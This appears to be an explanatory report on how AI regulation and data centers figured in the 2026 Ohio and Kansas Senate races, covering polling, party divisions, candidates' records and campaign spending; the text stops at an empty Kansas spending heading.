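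Poll questions about whether something would make people "less likely" to support a candidate mostly don't measure votes directly, because many of the people who say "less likely" were never going to support that candidate. If 100 voters favor a Republican senator by 52 to 48, and all 48 opponents and half of his supporters say his AI record makes them less likely to back him, the result is 74% "less likely." He still wins if only one of those 26 supporters switches to his opponent, but he loses if three do. A poll like this therefore can't show whether an issue will move the few voters needed to decide a close race.

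One election result also gives reason for caution. Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, spent over $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean in a Democratic primary in Illinois, and she won, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Her win is hard to reconcile with the idea that three-quarters of voters turn away from candidates with AI money, although many of her voters may not have known about the spending.

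Ads can supply that kind of information, and the Oregon poll suggests voters would have needed it. Voters in the poll tended to assume that their party agreed with them. For example, 74% of Republicans wanted to ban AI-generated images in campaign ads, but only 18% thought Democrats were more likely to take that position. A Republican who wants AI regulated has no reason to abandon a Republican senator over the issue until somebody shows that the senator disagrees. It therefore made sense to tell voters about a specific vote, but the message depended on there being a clear one.

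The wording of a question can also raise support. Demand Progress asked about a bill to "prevent states from regulating AI", which mentions what states would lose but not any federal rules that might replace their laws. A supporter of preemption could describe a similar bill as one national standard in place of 50 conflicting ones, and would probably find more support for it. Independent pollsters face the same problem. Fox News asked people to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, which favored the first answer because few people want to say that public safety should come second.

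### The argument inside the Democratic Party

Flaherty and Ganapathy could accept some of this uncertainty because they also wanted to win over other Democrats, and because Flaherty had called the House campaign partly an experiment. If the targeted Republicans lost, more Democrats might copy the message before 2028, even if no one could prove the ads caused the losses.

Many Democrats had already adopted a similar message. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding tech companies accountable, compared with two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The advocacy group argued that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, so more than 130 campaigns had independently found that this one worked. That probably overstates the evidence, because campaigns share pollsters and copy one another.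 The most common ads in the count also linked tech companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and those themes may be what tested well.

Other Democrats doubted that attacking the industry was wise. In Axios' *Inside Democrats AI division*, a House Democratic staffer said there might be an upside to condemning data centers as Bernie Sanders had, but "equal political risk" in seeming as "myopic and one-sided" as Republicans. Some in the party also feared losing more of Silicon Valley's support after the industry's move to the right. Even Democrats who wanted stronger rules disagreed about tone. Riki Parikh, who lobbies for AI safety, recommended the approach of centrists such as Senator Mark Warner of Virginia.

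Moderate House Democrats in the New Democrat Coalition instead proposed a visa for start-up founders, more money for scientific research and continued tax incentives for private research, according to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy*. Sam Liccardo, a California congressman who helped lead the effort, called Trump's "the most anti-innovation administration in American history". He was attacking Republicans for doing too little to help technology companies, the opposite of Tomorrow Together's criticism.

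Industry money strengthened the moderates. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported in September that Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had intervened in 15 Democratic primaries. By June, the network's three largest beneficiaries were all Democrats: Bean, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois and Ritchie Torres of New York. Think Big also endorsed Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, without spending on his race.

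These Democrats did not necessarily oppose regulation. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that all three Democrats Leading the Future endorsed in May had said AI needed to be regulated, citing reasons including privacy, jobs and the environment. The super PAC's stated aim was a national framework instead of separate state rules. A Democrat could accept that aim and still favor strict federal limits, so "lighter rules" describes what critics expected from the industry's money better than it describes the views of every candidate who benefited.

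Alex Bores's defeat casts doubt on Ganapathy's claim that opposing tech executives carried "zero risk". Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary despite support from a group linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future had spent $5.7 million on negative ads against him by June. One primary can't show that voters rejected his views on AI, and the industry's attacks at first brought his campaign welcome attention, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. But the race shows that a candidate who takes on the industry can face an expensive opposition campaign, even if voters agree with him.

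## Ohio: what was Jon Husted's record on AI, and how did it figure in the race?

Jon Husted's record as Ohio's lieutenant governor supports the charge that he sided with the AI industry, but his record as a senator mostly contradicts it. As lieutenant governor, he helped bring large data centers to the state and supported tax breaks for them. As a senator, he wrote bills to regulate the chatbots that children use and voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Ohio voters heard far more about his record as lieutenant governor, because Sherrod Brown made it a centerpiece of his campaign.

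### The data center deals

Husted was lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025. The Highland County Press' *Ohio US Senate candidates offer contrasting visions for data centers* credits him with a "pivotal role" in several billion-dollar data center projects. He backed tens of millions of dollars in tax breaks for past projects and defended new projects, arguing that they create construction jobs and give rural communities more property to tax.

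Brown used a much larger figure, saying Husted had given out-of-state corporations $2.5 billion in tax breaks to fill Ohio with 226 data centers. The smaller figure probably covers particular deals, while Brown's covers the state's tax breaks as a whole. A lieutenant governor can't enact a tax break, and Brown was more precise in an interview for WVXU's *Ohio’s U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026), where he said Husted had "pushed the legislature" to provide the money. Ohio had about 240 data centers by August 2026, but that total doesn't show how many would have gone elsewhere without the tax breaks or without Husted.

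The dispute grew when OpenAI joined a project on federal land in Pike County, in southern Ohio, with the chipmaker Nvidia, the developer S.B. Energy and the U.S. Department of Energy. According to The Times Leader's *Data centers front and center in Ohio Senate race* (2026), the site will draw 8 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of eight large power plants, and could bring 35,000 jobs through 2032. Truthdig reported that the plans include a gas-fired power plant larger than any now operating.

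### Brown's campaign

Brown began attacking Husted over data centers in July. *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reported two new ads on July 20. One Brown ad said Husted had "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities" to Ohio, according to WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat* (2026). Another said Husted had "been called the face of data centers in Ohio," a label Brown himself had used, and asked who Husted was really working for. By the start of early voting in October, Brown's side was running an ad that called Husted "their champion" in on-screen text, with the loud static of a data center as the only sound, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Republicans try to reshape the data center narrative*.

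Brown's proposals were less dramatic than his ads. He wanted to end the tax breaks, make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity, and let communities refuse them. He also wanted companies to treat their water safely and tell residents more before a project was approved. He did not call for a halt to construction, although a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban. He may have held back because construction unions strongly supported him, and many of them favor data centers for the work they bring.

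Husted's main reply was that Brown was "such a hypocrite" who used to issue news releases taking credit for data centers. WVXU did find an archived news release from a decade earlier in which Brown celebrated Amazon Web Services' investments in central Ohio. Few politicians in either party objected to the industry at the time. Brown answered in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio U.S. Senate candidates make their case to voters* (2026) that he had supported one project, in 2015 or 2016, without a big tax subsidy and with the knowledge of local communities. In calling Brown a hypocrite, Husted did not dispute Brown's account of what Husted had done as lieutenant governor.

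### Husted changes position

Husted moved toward Brown's position within weeks. On July 16, after Brown's ads had started, Husted introduced a bill on data centers' electricity costs. He was still defending the industry on July 22, saying on a conservative podcast that anyone "connected to a wire" was using a data center and that "we are the problem." Later that month, he said Ohio should stop awarding new data centers the statewide sales tax break, which he had once backed.

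He blamed the companies for the change in public opinion. They had "earned that backlash," he said, because they had not been forthcoming about jobs and lower property taxes and had not offered to pay communities' energy bills. But he still thought data centers were good for places that wanted them.

By the fall, Husted and Brown both said tech companies should pay for the power their data centers use, and both wanted communities to decide whether to accept a data center. They still differed over who was to blame for the existing projects and, to some extent, over tax breaks. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign* described Husted as supporting a pause in the breaks, whereas Brown wanted to end them permanently.

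Husted also said the federal government "shouldn't have anything to say" about where data centers go, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Data centers remain a flashpoint in Ohio's U.S. Senate race*. That principle is hard to apply to Pike County, where the federal government owns the land and is a partner in the project.

President Trump made it harder for Husted to win support for his new position. At an October rally with Husted in Dayton, Trump said of data centers, "We want them," and told the crowd they would bring Ohio a lot of money.

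### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Husted answered the charge that he had raised Ohioans' electricity bills with his bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, had introduced a similar bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), on June 18, four weeks before he introduced his. Their bill later passed the House, and Husted led the effort to get it through the Senate.

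When a very large customer connects to the electricity grid, the utility may have to build power plants, transmission lines or substations. If the utility spreads that cost across all its customers, households pay part of it. Under the standard in Husted's version, the large customer would pay the full extra cost, even if it later closed the site or canceled its contract. The customer would also have to provide financial guarantees before the utility started building.

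The standard applied only to data centers that had a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site and that sought or signed an electricity contract after the bill became law. It therefore would not have applied to the existing contracts of the data centers in Brown's ads.

It also would not have bound the states. The U.S. Senate bill gave state regulators one year to start considering the standard and two years to decide, and they could reject it. A state that had already adopted or formally considered a comparable standard for a utility did not have to consider it again. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* that Ohio already had special electricity terms for data centers. If those terms counted as comparable, Husted's bill would have required little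 or nothing new from Ohio regulators for the utilities those terms covered.

Husted described the bill more generously, telling News 5 Cleveland that it "requires data centers to build their own electricity infrastructure" so that no cost reached other customers. On the Senate floor, he called it the only available way to lower electricity prices, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Even if every state had adopted the standard, it would have limited future increases without reducing current electricity bills.

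### Why Democrats split over it

The House passed the Evans–Castor bill on September 16 by 417 votes to 3, with nearly every voting Democrat in favor. The next day, Husted asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, objected and asked the Senate to pass his own GRID Savings Act instead. Ohio's other senator, the Republican Bernie Moreno, then blocked Heinrich's bill, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reported.

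Republican leaders brought the House bill back on September 30. It got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed to advance. Four Democrats voted for it: Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire.

The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and said no company would have to comply, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. When a reporter asked why House Democrats had backed it, he said that "we don't vote for frauds." Heinrich's alternative would have required large data centers to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*.

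Schumer was right about what the bill required, and two Republicans came close to agreeing with him. Josh Hawley of Missouri said he would like to do more but that the bill was better than nothing, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina pointed out that states and localities manage most utilities. But a weak bill can still be worth passing, and more than 400 House members had thought this one was. Making every state regulator consider the question might have led some to protect households.

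Both parties also had the election in mind. Tillis said the bill "probably would help" Husted, and Republicans wanted Democrats on record voting against it. Democrats had an equally obvious reason to deny Husted a victory five weeks before the election. The Republican leader, John Thune, said that was their only plausible motive, but he ignored the real difference between a binding rule and a suggestion. The parties had also partly switched sides compared with the dispute over state AI laws, since Democrats now wanted a binding federal rule and Republicans wanted to leave the choice to the states.

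### The Republican memo

In August, Axios published a leaked memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. The memo described the race as "a dead heat" and called data centers the "sleeper issue" of the election cycle. It said data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck," and that Brown was using the issue "because it works."

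NPR said in *Democrat Sherrod Brown wins Ohio Senate race* (KJZZ, 2026) that it had not independently confirmed that the memo was authentic. CBS News and Egger, among others, treated it as the committee's work. Husted's campaign dismissed the idea that data centers would decide the race, and its spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, said many communities welcomed the centers for the tax revenue and jobs.

The memo, if genuine, is better evidence of what Republicans wanted tech companies to believe than of how many votes Husted was losing. The committee sent it to tech companies and asked for help with the industry's image, which it said campaigns and party committees could not repair on their own. The committee warned that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would avoid them. A party committee seeking an industry's help has a reason to tell that industry its own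 interests are at stake. The parts of the memo that reporters quoted included no public polling to support the claim about the anchor.

Within three weeks of the memo's publication, Build American AI began its Ohio television ads praising data centers. The ads were part of what was requested in the memo, but the timing doesn't prove that the memo prompted them.

### Husted's bills on AI itself

Husted began working on AI in the Senate well before Brown's ads. In September 2025, he introduced the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act, a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate human conversation and can act as a friend or romantic partner. According to the Office of Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (2025), the bill would have let minors use these chatbots only if a parent registered the account. It would also have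 required operators to block sexually explicit conversations with minors, alert parents when a child mentioned suicide or self-harm, and remind users every hour that they were not talking to a human.

In July 2026, Husted and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a revised version, the CHAT Act 2.0. It sorted chatbots into educational, companion and health products, with stricter rules for riskier ones. It would have prohibited companion chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves, engaging in romantic interactions with them or posing as licensed professionals. Companies would have had to assess the risks of some systems before releasing them. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could have enforced the law. The similarly named CHATBOT Act, which would set up family accounts for chatbots, is a different bill with different sponsors (Senate Commerce Committee,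 *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*).

The revision also made concessions to companies by exempting customer service bots and bots in video games, a change that the Office of Sen. Jon Husted's *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026) presented as a response to "several industry concerns." The exemptions are easy to defend, since a program that tracks a parcel poses little of the danger the bill was meant to address. They do not make it an industry bill, and Kim gave it equal support in the Office of Sen. Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026).

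Husted's other AI proposals would have required less of American AI companies. One addressed deepfake fraud. Another, with the Nevada Democrat Jacky Rosen, would have banned the Chinese AI service DeepSeek from federal devices. In May 2026, he joined a bill to give researchers and students shared access to data, software and other tools for AI work (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, *Husted joins bill to advance AI for Americans*, 2026). Its sponsors included Heinrich, who blocked the electricity bill four months later. None of these bills would have set safety rules for the most advanced models, the subject of New York's RAISE Act.

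Husted's view of state AI laws is harder to establish. In June 2025, members of both parties on an Ohio House committee wrote to him and Moreno to oppose the moratorium, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Rep. Cockley, House Tech & Innovation Committee Urge Ohio Senators* (2025). He voted to remove it soon afterward, but so did almost every other senator. His chatbot bills would have let state attorneys general enforce a federal law, which is different from letting states write their own, and his announcements of the bills did not mention preemption. He also called for local decisions on where to build data centers, but a senator could hold that view and still want one national law for AI models.

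### Did he side with the industry?

The charge about data centers is fair for most of Husted's career. He recruited them, supported tax breaks for them and kept defending them after they became unpopular. He changed his position on the tax breaks only when he was under attack, and his electricity legislation would have left the final decision to state regulators. In his favor, he endorsed the principle that the companies should pay, and many Ohio politicians, including Brown, shared his early support for data centers.

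On AI regulation, the same charge is much weaker. Husted proposed strict limits on companion chatbots, which are an AI product, almost a year before Brown's ads and a year before Tomorrow Together existed. The group's House ads warned that chatbots could "groom" children. If it used that theme against Husted, it was attacking a senator who had written two bills on the subject. A critic could still say he had done little about the most powerful models or the states' right to regulate them, but that is a charge of inaction, not of blocking rules.

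Husted told News 5 Cleveland that he was "the only one in this race who's actually fighting to hold data centers accountable." He was responding to Brown, who had been attacking him since July. His claim leaves out Brown's proposals to end the tax breaks and make data centers pay for their power.

### Two issues that voters heard together

Data centers and AI regulation involve some of the same companies but raise different questions. Fights over data centers are about electricity bills, water, farmland, taxes and noise, and utilities regulators, state legislatures and local governments make most of the decisions. AI regulation is about what companies must do to make a model or chatbot safe, and whether Congress or the states should write the rules. A strict chatbot law would not lower anybody's electricity bill. If Ohio banned new data centers, a company could still release an unsafe model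 that it had trained in Texas.

Ohio's debate over AI regulation took place mostly in the statehouse. After the moratorium failed, state Senator Louis Blessing, a Republican, introduced *S. C. R. No. 14*, a resolution urging Congress to reject any moratorium on state AI laws. The U.S. Senate campaign rarely addressed that question. Brown's best-known promises concerned the cost and location of data centers, and he did not emphasize preemption or the safety of AI models as much.

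Tomorrow Together's ads, described as being about AI regulation, began in late October, after Brown had spent more than three months attacking Husted over data centers. Viewers could easily have taken the new ads as more of the same criticism. That may have helped the group, because people already had a reason to think of Husted as close to the industry. The overlap also makes it very hard to tell whether a voter who turned against him over "AI" cared about state AI laws or an electricity bill. Some voters were unimpressed with both candidates. Nick Owens, an activist against data centers, told News 5 Cleveland that "both parties are complicit."

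### The result

Brown won with about 50.2% of the vote to Husted's 45.0%, a margin of roughly 240,000 votes. His lead was smaller on election night, when *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) reported him ahead by 1.9 points with 88% of the estimated vote counted. Libertarian Bill Redpath and the remaining candidates together took about 4.8%. Since Brown had a majority, Husted would have lost even if all of their voters had chosen him.

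Ohio Secretary of State Frank LaRose certified the results on December 4, according to K99.1 FM's *Secretary of State certifies official results in Ohio* (2026). He can still amend the certification if audits or recounts change the totals.

Husted's term ends on December 15 under state law, and LaRose's office has said he will serve all of it (Evans, *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026). Brown told News 5 Cleveland that he expected to take office around then, about two weeks before the other new senators, though Senate leaders had not yet given him a date (*Sherrod Brown talks election win and attending the orientation*, 2026). Brown must run again in 2028 to keep the seat.

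## Kansas: was Roger Marshall on the side of the AI industry?

Roger Marshall was harder than Jon Husted to portray as a friend of the AI industry. In July 2026, three months before Tomorrow Together announced its ads, he said Kansans were "on fire" against data centers and that he supported the counties that had paused them. He also opposed tax breaks for data centers, according to Semafor, which hosted the Washington event where he spoke. He was closer to the industry on rules for AI itself, but the evidence is mostly his own statements, since the Senate held few votes on the subject.

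### Marshall on data centers

*Senator Marshall*, a transcript of the July event from Marshall's office, gives his reasons. He said counties needed to figure out how data centers affect water and electricity. He saw no case for tax breaks, because data centers bring few jobs once they are built. He also worried about household bills, and said Panasonic's new factory in Kansas had raised electricity rates for everyone in the area.

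Marshall did not support a statewide moratorium like the one Governor Kathy Hochul had imposed in New York that month. He said the decision was a zoning matter that belonged to counties. He could back county moratoriums without having to do anything in Washington, because U.S. senators don't vote on county zoning or state sales taxes.

Still, Marshall had sided against the developers, and he sounded very different from President Trump, who welcomed data centers at the October rally in Ohio. Marshall voted with Trump 98% of the time, according to *Where do Kansas candidates stand on data centers and term limits?* (2026) from KCUR, a public radio station in Kansas City. KCUR listed a few disagreements between them, including over beef imports and a threat to aircraft jobs in Wichita, but did not list data centers.

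Marshall's clearest Senate vote on data centers came on September 30, when he and Kansas's other senator, Jerry Moran, voted to advance the electricity bill Husted was promoting, as Salina Post's *Despite Moran, Marshall's vote Data Center Bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reported. The bill would not have bound the states, so Democrats could dismiss the vote as a gesture, but they could not fairly call it a vote for the data center companies. Marshall never had to vote on the Democrats' binding alternative.

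### Marshall on AI itself

Marshall supported the county moratoriums, but a politician can oppose data centers and still want few rules for AI companies. At the July event, he said preempting state AI laws was "just impossible right now" and compared himself to Goldilocks, who wanted things neither too hot nor too cold. He may have meant that Congress lacked the votes or that the time was wrong. Neither would make him an opponent of preemption in principle, but he wasn't campaigning for it. In 2025, he had voted with the 99–1 majority to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.

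Marshall was more definite about children. He said pornography and the targeting of children were probably what worried him most about AI, and he was ready to pass a law on them, most likely as part of a larger social media bill. He expected national security to influence Congress's decisions on AI more than jobs would. His greatest fear was that terrorists or foreign governments would break the encryption that protects data by combining AI with quantum computers, which could solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers.

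Marshall also helped introduce a bill on AI and older people with Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. According to EIN Presswire's *In Case You Missed It… Sens. Rick Scott, Mark Kelly, Roger Marshall* (2026), it would direct federal research into how tools such as chatbots and voice assistants affect older Americans. The seniors' group AARP and the American Medical Association supported it. Husted's chatbot bills went further because they would have restricted AI products, and Marshall seems to have written nothing as strict.

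Marshall made his most useful statement for an opponent on October 21, in the last debate of the campaign, when he said AI regulation needed a "light touch" and the United States could not let China get ahead of the American military. KMUW, a public radio station in Wichita, reported the remarks in *Control of the Senate goes through Kansas* (2026). In the same answer, he called for full transparency and for protecting children and privacy. He may have meant real requirements, since many AI bills would force companies to disclose how they test their models, but KMUW's report gives no details.

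### What the ads could point to

Tomorrow Together announced its ads two days after that debate. "Light touch" would have suited an attack ad well, because it is short and Marshall had just said it in public. But the group may have finished the ads before he said it, and their scripts have not become public.

The group's House ads had linked AI to job losses, which Marshall also discussed in the July transcript. He said that AI was already eliminating thousands of jobs at companies such as Meta and Amazon, but that he wasn't fearful of the change, which he compared to the decline of farm work since his grandfather's day. Anyone working in data entry, he said, "better be figuring out what Plan B is." He and his wife had both gone to community college, and he trusted community and technical colleges to retrain people. He doubted that federal money would solve the problem. In context, he was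 warning workers about a danger he took seriously, though an ad could easily have made his remarks sound callous.

Marshall also wanted Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use, to use AI to speed up the approvals that insurers often require before a treatment. In his example, the software would check a doctor's request for a hip replacement and email the nurse if something was missing. He was describing a check of the paperwork rather than a decision about who gets surgery, and he said of medicine in general that a human should stay "in the loop."

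An ad could also have tied him to Trump, who opposed new AI rules. Marshall's 98% record makes that link plausible, but the figure covers votes on every subject, so it is almost no evidence of his position on AI.

None of this supports a claim that Marshall had voted to block state AI laws or had promoted data centers. It is fair to say that he wanted fewer rules for AI companies than many voters did, because he favored light regulation and had proposed little that would bind the companies building the most powerful models. But he had also said that preemption, the industry's main request to Congress, was impossible for now.

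News coverage of the race includes no reply from Marshall to the ads. His debate answer, given before the group announced the ads, suggests he would have pointed to China and his support for protecting children.

### Hamilton's position

Marshall's Democratic opponent, Adam Hamilton, spoke about AI more dramatically, calling it "a potential existential threat to the human race" at the October debate and saying a light touch was not enough. His language was close to the "sci-fi register" that the Democratic analyst David Shor had recommended to politicians that month.

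Hamilton's policy was much vaguer. He said he didn't want to overregulate AI and would work with experts to develop rules, but he had no specific policies to push for. The AP later described Tomorrow Together's money as spent on behalf of candidates calling for more regulation. That description fits Hamilton only loosely, because he never said what the regulation should require. Marshall had at least named some things he wanted to protect. Neither man said much about preemption in his answer.

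They differed even less on data centers. According to Ledonne's *Kansas political candidates' stances on data center development* (2026), Hamilton wanted local communities to decide whether to accept them, the companies to cover their own costs, and water supplies and household bills to be protected. Marshall could have agreed with nearly all of that. KCUR's *In a tight Kansas race, where do the U.S. Senate candidates stand* (2026) concluded that the two "largely agree" on the need to regulate data centers, and that Hamilton had echoed Marshall's call to stay ahead of China with the right guardrails.

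Unlike Sherrod Brown in Ohio, Hamilton had never held office, so Marshall had no old vote or news release to cite as evidence of hypocrisy.

### Why an AI ad might work in Kansas

Kansans had reason to be angry about AI well before the Senate race. In April 2025, the legislature passed Senate Bill 98, which exempts developers of large data centers for 20 years from state and local sales tax on construction, equipment and maintenance. To qualify, a developer must invest at least $250 million over five years, create 20 jobs within two years, buy power from local utilities for ten years and commit to conserving cooling water.

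The bill passed the Kansas House by 85 votes to 37 and the state Senate by 26 to 8, with support from both parties, and Democratic Governor Laura Kelly signed it. HPPR's *Debate about Kansas law incentivizing data center construction charges up governor's race* (2026) traced the plan to an earlier bill that legislators introduced at the request of NetChoice, a trade association for companies including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. People who wanted to argue that the industry wrote its own rules could cite this as a local example, but Marshall was in Washington and had no part in it.

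At least a dozen data center proposals followed, and local opposition grew with them. In May 2026, commissioners in Leavenworth County voted 3 to 2 for a 90-day moratorium while residents argued over a 1,000-acre project near Tonganoxie. That month, developers gave up on a project in Gardner after the city refused to offer incentives, according to Gamboa, in *Kansas legislator calls for data center moratorium in Johnson and Miami counties*. The legislator, Republican Doug Shane, asked every city and county government in the two counties to support a pause, and said he would seek a special session of the legislature if they went ahead with the projects instead. By July, Marshall was saying that "several dozen" of the state's 105 counties had moratoriums.

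Some of this anger was about AI as well as water and electricity. Residents complained about noise, air pollution and "the threat of artificial intelligence," according to *Kansas Democrats face political consequences for embracing public uprising against data centers* (Smith, 2026). Supporters promised construction jobs and property tax revenue. Marshall wondered whether the opposition came from fear of losing jobs to AI. If he was right, an ad about AI rules could have reached people who had first become angry about data centers.

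The issue also crossed party lines, which mattered because Hamilton, a Democrat, could not win Kansas with Democrats alone. The state has about 900,000 registered Republicans and 500,000 Democrats, and more voters belong to no party than to the Democrats. Ledonne's *Data centers capture attention of voters ahead of Missouri, Kansas primary elections* found that when candidates around Kansas City were asked for their views, their answers followed local opinion more than party. The industry also seems to have thought Kansans' opinions were worth trying to change, since Build American AI ordered $1.1 million in ads there that fall, according to a count Truthdig published.

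But Marshall had already taken the popular position on data centers, so an ad linking him to them would have been easy to rebut. An ad about AI models would have had to interest voters in a less familiar subject during the last days of the campaign.

### The governor's race took the issue

Data centers mattered more in the contest to replace Kelly. Both nominees, the Republican Ty Masterson and the Democrat Cindy Holscher, had voted for the tax exemption as state senators. Holscher changed her mind after about 80 town halls and called for a statewide freeze on new projects. Masterson stood by the law and accused her of shifting with public opinion. He argued that local officials could still refuse a project and promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. Holscher replied that he worked for his donors, citing about $1 million that technology interests had spent to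 support him.

A Kansan who voted on data centers could see a difference between Masterson and Holscher in the governor's race, but would have struggled to find one between Marshall and Hamilton in the Senate race. Rebecca Davis, a Tonganoxie resident who opposed the project there, told KSHB that data centers might be "the defining moment of the November election" and that they were for her, but she was talking about the choice for governor (*Masterson, Holscher diverge on data centers as Kansas governor's race heats up*).

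### How much AI figured in the Senate campaign

The Senate candidates spent most of their time on living costs, health care and the war in Iran, which had raised the price of the diesel farmers depend on. At their first debate, at the Kansas State Fair on September 12, they argued about tariffs, the war and Trump's promise of $5,000 dividend checks, according to KCUR's *Kansas' first U.S. Senate and governor debates got pretty raucous* (2026). The candidates for governor faced a question about data centers the same day. KMUW's *Kansas Senate candidates tangle over Trump, agriculture and immigration in fair debate* (2026) covered the Senate candidates' exchanges on immigration and beef and did not mention AI.

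AI came up at the October debate as one topic among many. KCUR's guide to the Senate candidates covered data centers in two short paragraphs, after long passages on affordability and health care. On October 23, the day Tomorrow Together announced its ads, the station answered common questions from voters. They asked what the candidates for governor thought of data centers, while their questions about the Senate race were whether Marshall ever disagreed with Trump and where the candidates stood on term limits.

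Data centers were a bigger issue in local contests. The Johnson County Post's *Kansas House candidates on the issues* (2026) made them one of five subjects in a questionnaire based on what readers wanted to ask, alongside property taxes, schools and housing. Matt Harris, a political scientist at Park University, told Ledonne before the August primary that he expected the issue to grow and "work its way up the levels of government." That had only begun to happen in the Senate race by late October, so Tomorrow Together was trying to raise a subject that neither candidate had made central to his campaign.

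### The result

Hamilton beat Marshall. The AP called the race at about 10:25 p.m. on election night, when Hamilton led 52% to 45% with 90% of the votes counted, according to the radio station KSAL. David Graham, the Libertarian, had about 3%. These figures are unofficial, and Hamilton's lead had been narrowing during the count, so his certified margin may be smaller than 7 points. Great Bend Tribune's *Kansas 2026 General Election Results* (2026) shows that he still led after all 4,168 precincts had reported.

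Hamilton carried the populous counties around Kansas City and Wichita, while Marshall led in rural areas. At least two counties voted for both Hamilton and Masterson, who defended the data center law.

Kansas had last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1932, and Trump won the state by more than 16 points in 2024, according to CBS News (2026). Marshall won his first term by 11 points (CBS News, *Republican-turned-Democrat aims to flip Kansas Senate seat blue for first time*). In July, when he spoke in Washington about data centers, the University of Virginia's Center for Politics still rated his seat safe for Republicans. It changed the rating to "leans Democratic" the day before the election.

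## How large was $2.5 million beside the other money, and who paid?

Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million was a small sum for a Senate race. Even if the group had spent all of it in Ohio, it would have been only about 0.6% of the money in that contest. But few groups spent much on AI in close general-election races, and Tomorrow Together was one of the larger spenders on the issue in those races. Its donors have not been confirmed.

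### Ohio

Spending on the Ohio race had passed $422 million by mid-October, according to NPR, and the AP later put the total above $500 million. The group's whole Senate budget was 0.6% of the first figure and at most 0.5% of the second.

Those totals include money spent to help Husted, so spending against him is a fairer comparison. Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026*, a page that tracks the race's ads and finances, put outside groups' reported spending against Husted at $112.3 million as of October 28. Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million would be about 2.2% of that, whether or not the total already includes it.

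The real share was probably lower, because the sum Gold reported also covered Kansas. The split is unconfirmed, so the table shows Ohio's share under three assumptions.

| Assumed split | Spent in Ohio | Share of $422 million total | Share of $112.3 million against Husted | Left for Kansas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in Ohio | $2.5 million | 0.6% | 2.2% | $0 |
| By population | $2.0 million | 0.5% | 1.8% | $0.5 million |
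| Even | $1.25 million | 0.3% | 1.1% | $1.25 million |

Voters cast about 4.6 million ballots in the race, judging by Brown's margin. By mid-October, the campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $90 per vote, while Tomorrow Together spent at most 54 cents.

Outside groups had reported spending $236.6 million on Husted's side, with $168.8 million against Brown and $67.8 million for Husted. Brown's side had $123.7 million, nearly all of it spent attacking Husted. Brown made up some of the difference through his own campaign, which had raised $68.4 million to Husted's $19.9 million. Campaign money also buys more television time, because stations must offer candidates their lowest rates in the last 60 days before a general election. Super PACs and other outside groups pay market rates, so Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million bought less airtime than the same sum from Brown would have.

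Several groups spent far more than Tomorrow Together. The Republican super PAC SLF PAC had put $80.3 million into opposing Brown, 32 times what Tomorrow Together budgeted for ads against both senators. Senate Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats, announced an additional $24 million for Ohio television. It planned to focus those ads on tariffs, the war in Iran and Medicaid cuts, so most Ohioans who saw an ad against Husted that fall probably saw one that wasn't about AI.

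Even some of the smaller groups spent more than Tomorrow Together's $2.5 million. By August, Americans for Prosperity Action and its partner LIBRE Action, which courts Latino voters, had together put over $5 million into supporting Husted in Ohio, according to The Daily Signal's *Grassroots Support for Jon Husted Continues* (2026).

Brown's own ads are the closest comparison in subject. His campaign had spent $2.4 million on ads about Husted's support for data centers by late August, according to figures from the ad tracker AdImpact cited by Truthdig. Two months later, Tomorrow Together budgeted slightly more than that for ads in two states.

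### Kansas

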